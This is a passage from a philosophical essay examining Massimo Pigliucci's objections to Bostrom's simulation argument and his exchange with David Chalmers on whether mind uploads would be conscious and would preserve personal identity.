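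The comparison is less damaging if Chalmers is right about tables. Simulated people could then know much about their world and be wrong only in thinking that there is nothing beyond it. Schwarz admits that in that case the simulation argument may not undermine itself. He also admits that his low starting probability begs the question against someone who believes the hypothesis, but he thinks that is the right way to treat a skeptic. However, our ordinary beliefs about technology give us some reason to expect simulations, unlike the plum-jam world. The real disagreement is over whether that reason is enough to overcome a very low starting probability, and Schwarz has not settled it.

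Pigliucci doesn't appear to have objected to the indifference step. The doubts raised on the podcast count against Johnson's equal split, but that split divides belief among rival accounts of the future, which Bostrom's rule does not do.

### Can anyone test it?

Pigliucci also told Vice that the idea is "entirely empirically untestable" and therefore not science. *Not All Bad Science Is Created Equal (Simulated Universes Content)*, which Vice published the next day, replied that we could test it by building a simulated universe. It added that the idea might be no less testable than string theory or the multiverse.

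If we built a simulation containing conscious people, we would show that such simulations are possible and that at least one civilization wants to run them. Kipping calculates that this would make it very probable that we are simulated ourselves. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* is more cautious, because success would also rule out that we live in a simulation that cannot support another one inside it. Pigliucci would ask how the builders knew that their simulated people were conscious. If they couldn't tell, they would not know whether they had created people or only a very detailed model of them. Failure would prove little, since we might be in a simulation that prevents us from building our own.

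Bostrom argues more broadly that there could be evidence for or against the hypothesis. The simulators could make a window pop up in front of you with a message that you live in a simulation, which would be good evidence that you do. Evidence could also be indirect. Suppose you give each of his three propositions a probability of one third, and then learn that civilizations hardly ever destroy themselves. That rules out the first proposition, and if you still think the other two equally likely, the probability that we are simulated rises to one half. If you learned instead that nearly every civilization destroys itself, that probability would fall almost to zero.

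This shows that calling the hypothesis "entirely" untestable is too strong. But evidence about civilizations tests it only indirectly, and we cannot use that evidence to choose the starting probabilities. Direct tests are much harder to find. In 2014 the physicist Silas Beane and colleagues proposed looking for signs that space is a grid, which might appear in the arrival directions of the most energetic cosmic rays. Bostrom doubts that advanced simulators would use such a crude method, and says they could fake the results of an experiment. He also thinks it might be wiser not to run a decisive test if one existed, since simulators who wanted an undisturbed history might switch off a simulation whose inhabitants had discovered they were in one.

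Pigliucci is right that if simulators can fake any result, no experiment could show that we are *not* in a simulation. He also rejected supposed evidence that we are in one. Terrile, the NASA scientist, reportedly thought that the world looks pixelated at the smallest scale. Pigliucci answered that physicists do not think of quarks that way, and cited a book by James Ladyman and Don Ross which argues that reality has no bottom level and so, as he put it, cannot be pixelated.

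It is less clear why being untestable should count against Bostrom's argument, which is philosophical. Later in the same interview, Pigliucci said that one of the best things about philosophy is its freedom to run thought experiments beyond the reach of science. He objected to people making too much of bad or uninformative ones. That objection is fair, but being untestable does not by itself show that Bostrom's argument is bad or uninformative.

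### Skepticism and "religion for nerds"

Pigliucci told VICE that he treats radical skepticism as a "humility check", a reminder of how little we know, but still gets his coffee on the assumption that it is real. Bostrom similarly says that if we are in a simulation, we should do roughly what we should do otherwise, and he recommends brushing your teeth and being kind.

Bostrom denies that his argument is skeptical. A skeptic points out that you can't be certain you are not a brain in a vat. Bostrom says such uncertainty would hardly be worth arguing for. If only a tiny fraction of people were simulated, you couldn't be completely certain that you weren't one of them, but you would have no serious reason to worry. His argument is meant to raise your confidence in a claim about the world, so the objection that skepticism leads nowhere doesn't answer it.

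Pigliucci's comparison with Berkeley has a similar weakness. Berkeley's idealism leaves no physical things outside minds, but a simulated world would depend on a physical computer that somebody built. The two views are alike in that both make the objects around us depend on something we cannot see.

Pigliucci's misstatement of Bostrom's conclusion made the simulation argument look closer to the ideas of Berkeley and Descartes than it is. He began with the right conditions, that simulating minds is possible and that some civilization is able and curious enough to do it, but then dropped them. This left only a claim about hidden reality, whereas Bostrom concludes that at least one of three propositions is true.

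Pigliucci also called the idea "religion for nerds", in which the simulator replaces God and the unpleasant parts of the Old Testament are left out. He suspected that much of its appeal comes from the fear of death. Vice doubted this, since dying in a simulated universe seems much the same as dying in a real one. But Bostrom says that an afterlife in another simulation would be a real possibility, and that simulators could watch us, intervene in our world and reward good behavior. He mentions a lifelong atheist who became an agnostic on hearing the argument. The simulators would still be natural beings, subject to the laws of their own world, and neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Johnson points out that our simulators might have died and left the simulation running.

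Johnson was on the podcast because of his religious use of the hypothesis. He argues that many believers are convinced God exists but can't explain why a good God would create a world with earthquakes and disease. They should conclude, he says, that someone else made this world, most likely a programmer. When a reader objected that a 20% chance doesn't force anyone to believe anything, Johnson conceded that "logically forced" was too strong and said he should have written "rationally forced".

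Pigliucci's phrase may well explain why some people like the idea of a simulator, but it has no bearing on whether one exists. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on anyone wanting it to be true.

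## How the objections relate to his case against mind uploading

In 2014 Pigliucci returned to the question of whether software can be conscious, in a debate with Chalmers about mind uploading. Chalmers defends the kind of assumption about minds that Bostrom takes for granted in his simulation argument.

David Chalmers and Pigliucci both wrote chapters for *Intelligence Unbound*, edited by Blackford and Broderick (2014). Chalmers (2014) asks whether an upload would be conscious and, if so, whether it would be the same person as the original. Pigliucci's reply, "Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Counter-Analysis" (2014), answers "probably not" to both questions. The legal philosopher John Danaher examined the exchange in two articles for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

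### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers describes three kinds of uploading. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the results into a computer model. Nondestructive uploading would collect the same information with a scanner that leaves the brain unharmed. In gradual uploading, tiny robots attach to neurons, learn to imitate them and then replace them. A robot might also send the neuron's processing by radio to a computer outside the head.

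Chalmers uses gradual uploading to argue that an upload would be conscious. Suppose each neuron's replacement responds to signals exactly as the neuron would have. The person then behaves as before and still says they are conscious, even when no neurons are left. Their consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded away or stayed.

If consciousness vanished suddenly, a single replacement must have ended it. But the robots could have made that replacement in ten smaller steps, and each of those in smaller steps still, until the loss of one tiny component would have to end all experience. Chalmers finds that extremely unlikely. If consciousness faded, the person would at some stage see only in black and white, for example, while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone whose mind was working normally could be so wrong about their own experience.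 He concludes that consciousness would stay, and that any system with the same pattern of causes and effects as a brain would have the same experiences, whatever it was made of.

The fading qualia argument is the defense of substrate independence that Bostrom's paper lacks. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls it arguably the strongest such defense, although he thinks it can be resisted. Danaher, who leans toward functionalism, suspects that the case against fading may presuppose functionalism. A biological naturalist could say that a person with a half-replaced brain would be wrong about their experience because the chips would reproduce the brain's reports of experience without producing the experience itself.

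Chalmers also puts the burden of proof on those who deny that silicon could be conscious. Nobody knows how either neurons or silicon could be conscious, so he thinks we should assume that both can be until someone finds a relevant difference. But we have good evidence that creatures with brains are conscious, even if we can't explain it, and no comparable evidence about chips.

### Pigliucci's objections to functionalism

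Chalmers describes biological theorists as holding that no nonbiological system can be conscious. As Blackford explains in his introduction to the collection, Pigliucci rejects that description because he allows that some unknown nonbiological system might have the same causal powers as a brain.

In his second IEET article, Danaher finds four reasons in Pigliucci's chapter for doubting that uploads would be conscious. Two concern the computational theory of mind. One is the complaint about the Church-Turing thesis from Pigliucci's 2013 essay. The other relies on Fodor's distinction between "modular" mental processes, which are specialized and largely self-contained, and "global" ones, which can draw on anything a person knows. Fodor thought only the modular ones were computational in a strong sense, and Pigliucci counts consciousness as global.

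Danaher rejects both arguments. He calls the use of Fodor little more than an appeal to authority, since Pigliucci gives no details of Fodor's case and doesn't mention Steven Pinker's published reply. He also thinks Pigliucci's idea of computation is too narrow, because an upload need not run on a conventional digital computer. These criticisms seem fair. Chalmers can also agree with Fodor as easily as Bostrom can.

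Danaher thinks the two objections to functionalism are stronger. The first is that a simulation of a process, such as photosynthesis, can match it step by step and still lack what matters about it. Chalmers already accepts this for many properties, and says that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. His replacement argument is meant to show that consciousness is different, so the comparison with photosynthesis doesn't rebut that argument.

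The second objection is about materials. Pigliucci points out that life on Earth is based on carbon, and that silicon is the only other element able to form similarly complex molecules. Danaher doubts the comparison with life because he thinks wholly digital living things are possible. But Pigliucci makes the same point about neurons, which have to grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemical signals, and could not do this if their chemistry changed too radically. He calls it "an exclusively empirical question" whether silicon neurons would work as well as carbon ones, and we do not know the answer.

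This directly challenges gradual replacement. Chalmers openly assumes that perfect working substitutes for neurons are possible, so he can ask whether they would preserve consciousness. Danaher calls this a "pretty colossal assumption". He says we can build a mechanical heart because we can tell from the outside everything a heart has to do, but we can't tell from the outside which details of the brain matter for consciousness. Parra once relied on such substitutes as a reason to care about digital consciousness, but in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* (2025) no longer thinks the idea survives scrutiny.

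Danaher summarizes Pigliucci as arguing that a conscious upload is impossible because we don't know how to make a perfect working copy of the brain. Not knowing how to build something doesn't make it impossible, and Pigliucci's own words are more cautious. The comparison with the heart is also a little unfair to Chalmers. Chalmers's substitutes only have to affect their neighbors as the old neurons did, which scientists could check from the outside, and the thought experiment is then supposed to show that consciousness would survive. Still, a chip might be unable to do everything a neuron does. Pigliucci has shown that the first step of the replacement argument is unproven, but not what would be wrong with the later steps if the chips worked.

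Pigliucci also charges that anyone who denies that human consciousness may depend on human biology is a dualist, someone who separates the mind from the physical world. *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, reports this charge and rejects it on the grounds that uploading requires only the familiar distinction between software and hardware. That seems right, since a functionalist can hold that a mind always needs some physical system to run on. Chalmers is a dualist of a sort, because he thinks consciousness involves properties beyond physical ones, but his replacement argument doesn't require dualism.

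### Would the upload be you?

Even a conscious upload might be somebody else. In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, the philosopher Wang Huaping turns the doubts about consciousness and identity into a dilemma. Wang argues that survival as an unconscious upload would be pointless, and that if the upload were conscious, its consciousness would belong to it and not to you.

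Chalmers agrees that having the same experiences does not make two beings the same person. If someone killed you, you would be dead even if a twin identical to you down to the last molecule lived on. He then gives two arguments about uploading that lead to opposite conclusions.

The first argument begins with technicians scanning the brain of a man called Dave without harming it. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave with the old brain and DigiDave in the computer. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave, and keeps his friends and possessions, while DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is only a copy when the original brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave, so destructive uploading would kill Dave.

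Pigliucci makes the same argument. If destructive uploading differs from nondestructive uploading only in that it destroys the original, he says, then in destructive uploading "we just committed suicide". He also thinks it self-evident that Captain Kirk dies whenever he steps into the transporter in *Star Trek*, but professional philosophers are less sure. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 of them, in which 38% accepted or leaned toward the view that a person would survive a teleporter that rebuilt them from new matter, while 31% favored the view that the person would die.

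There are two main replies to the argument. The first is that Dave survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, which is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave if not. On this view, oddly, whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to somebody else. The second is that Dave has two futures. Disagreeable Me, commenting on *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading*, compared this to a river that forks, where it would be wrong to call one branch the original and the other a copy. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply. Danaher calls it a stretch because he thinks BioDave is simply Dave under a new name. Either way, Pigliucci has to do more than claim that the answer is obvious.

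In his second argument, Chalmers returns to gradual uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Losing 1% doesn't seem enough to end his existence, so he should still be there after each month, including the last. If he can survive this over years, he can presumably survive it over hours or minutes. At the limit, the surgeons replace everything at once, which is destructive uploading. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive the gradual procedure. He leans toward thinking they would survive the instant one too, but says he would hesitate before trying it.

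Danaher thinks Chalmers makes the better case on personal identity. He says Pigliucci's argument adds nothing to the one Chalmers had already given and ignores gradual uploading, the form of uploading Chalmers is most confident a person would survive.

The second criticism may be slightly too harsh. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that replacing parts of a brain is not uploading, and notes that Pigliucci made a similar criticism in his chapter. Replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit is not faxing it, because faxing sends information and produces a second sheet. Goldwater concludes that a mind could be uploaded only if it were like a novel, which survives in any copy, and not like a painting, which is lost if someone burns the original. So even if Dave survives gradual replacement, that is no reason to think he would survive being scanned and copied. Goldwater grants,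 for the sake of argument, that a silicon brain would be conscious.

This point helps Pigliucci resist the step from gradual to instant uploading, but it doesn't show that Dave would die in the gradual procedure, whatever we call it. It is also less convincing if the robots send each neuron's processing by radio to an outside computer, because Dave's mind would end up running there without anyone scanning and copying the whole brain. So Danaher is right that Pigliucci gives no good reason to think gradual uploading would be fatal if the replacements worked and preserved consciousness.

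### What each argument needs

Pigliucci himself connected uploading with the simulation argument when he told VICE that it doesn't make much sense to say we could "simulate" consciousness inside a computer, or "upload" it to become immortal. If no program can be conscious, he is right to reject both. But each also depends on a claim that the other doesn't need.

| Claim | Needed for the simulation argument? | Needed for surviving as an upload? | Pigliucci's side of the dispute |
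|---|---|---|---|
| A suitable computer could be conscious | Yes | Yes | Consciousness probably depends on particular biological processes |
| A person could survive the move from brain to computer | No | Yes | The upload would be a copy |
| Interested civilizations would run a great many simulations | Yes | No | We know too little about how long civilizations last or what they want |

The last objection is mostly about whether any civilizations would be interested in running simulations, and less about how many each would run. It has no bearing on uploading, which requires only one civilization to master the technique.

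The identity objection has no force against Bostrom's argument, which does not require simulated people to have had earlier biological selves. Suppose the simulators recreated Napoleon exactly, with all his memories. If Pigliucci is right, the simulated man would be a copy and the real Napoleon would still be dead, but the copy would count as one more simulated person. Anyone who says that even a conscious upload would be a copy has granted, for the sake of argument, that software can be conscious, which Bostrom's argument requires.

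Pigliucci's doubts about consciousness apply to both ideas, but uploading could avoid them more easily. Someone who wants to survive needs only one artificial brain, and it could be made of special hardware that physically does whatever neurons do. Pigliucci already allows that some kind of nonbiological system might be conscious. Bostrom's argument requires minds that an ordinary computer can run efficiently and in enormous numbers. If every simulated person needed a purpose-built artificial brain, we could no longer use his estimate of the computing power required to work out how many such people there could be. A successful silicon neuron would therefore strongly support gradual uploading, but it wouldn't by itself show that software can be conscious. Chalmers would say that it takes us most of the way to that conclusion, because once the robots have moved every neuron's processing to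 an outside computer, all that remains of the brain is a running program.

Pigliucci suspects that the fear of death makes such ideas appealing. This is more plausible for uploading than for the simulation argument, because supporters of uploading openly present it as a way to live longer. Chalmers ends his chapter by hoping that a future civilization will reconstruct him from his writings, "if only to prove me wrong".

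In his introduction to the collection, Broderick anticipates the charge that uploading is a religious hope in disguise. He answers that if the mind is only the working of the brain and body, nothing prevents us from copying it into another material. Pigliucci would accept the premise but not the conclusion.
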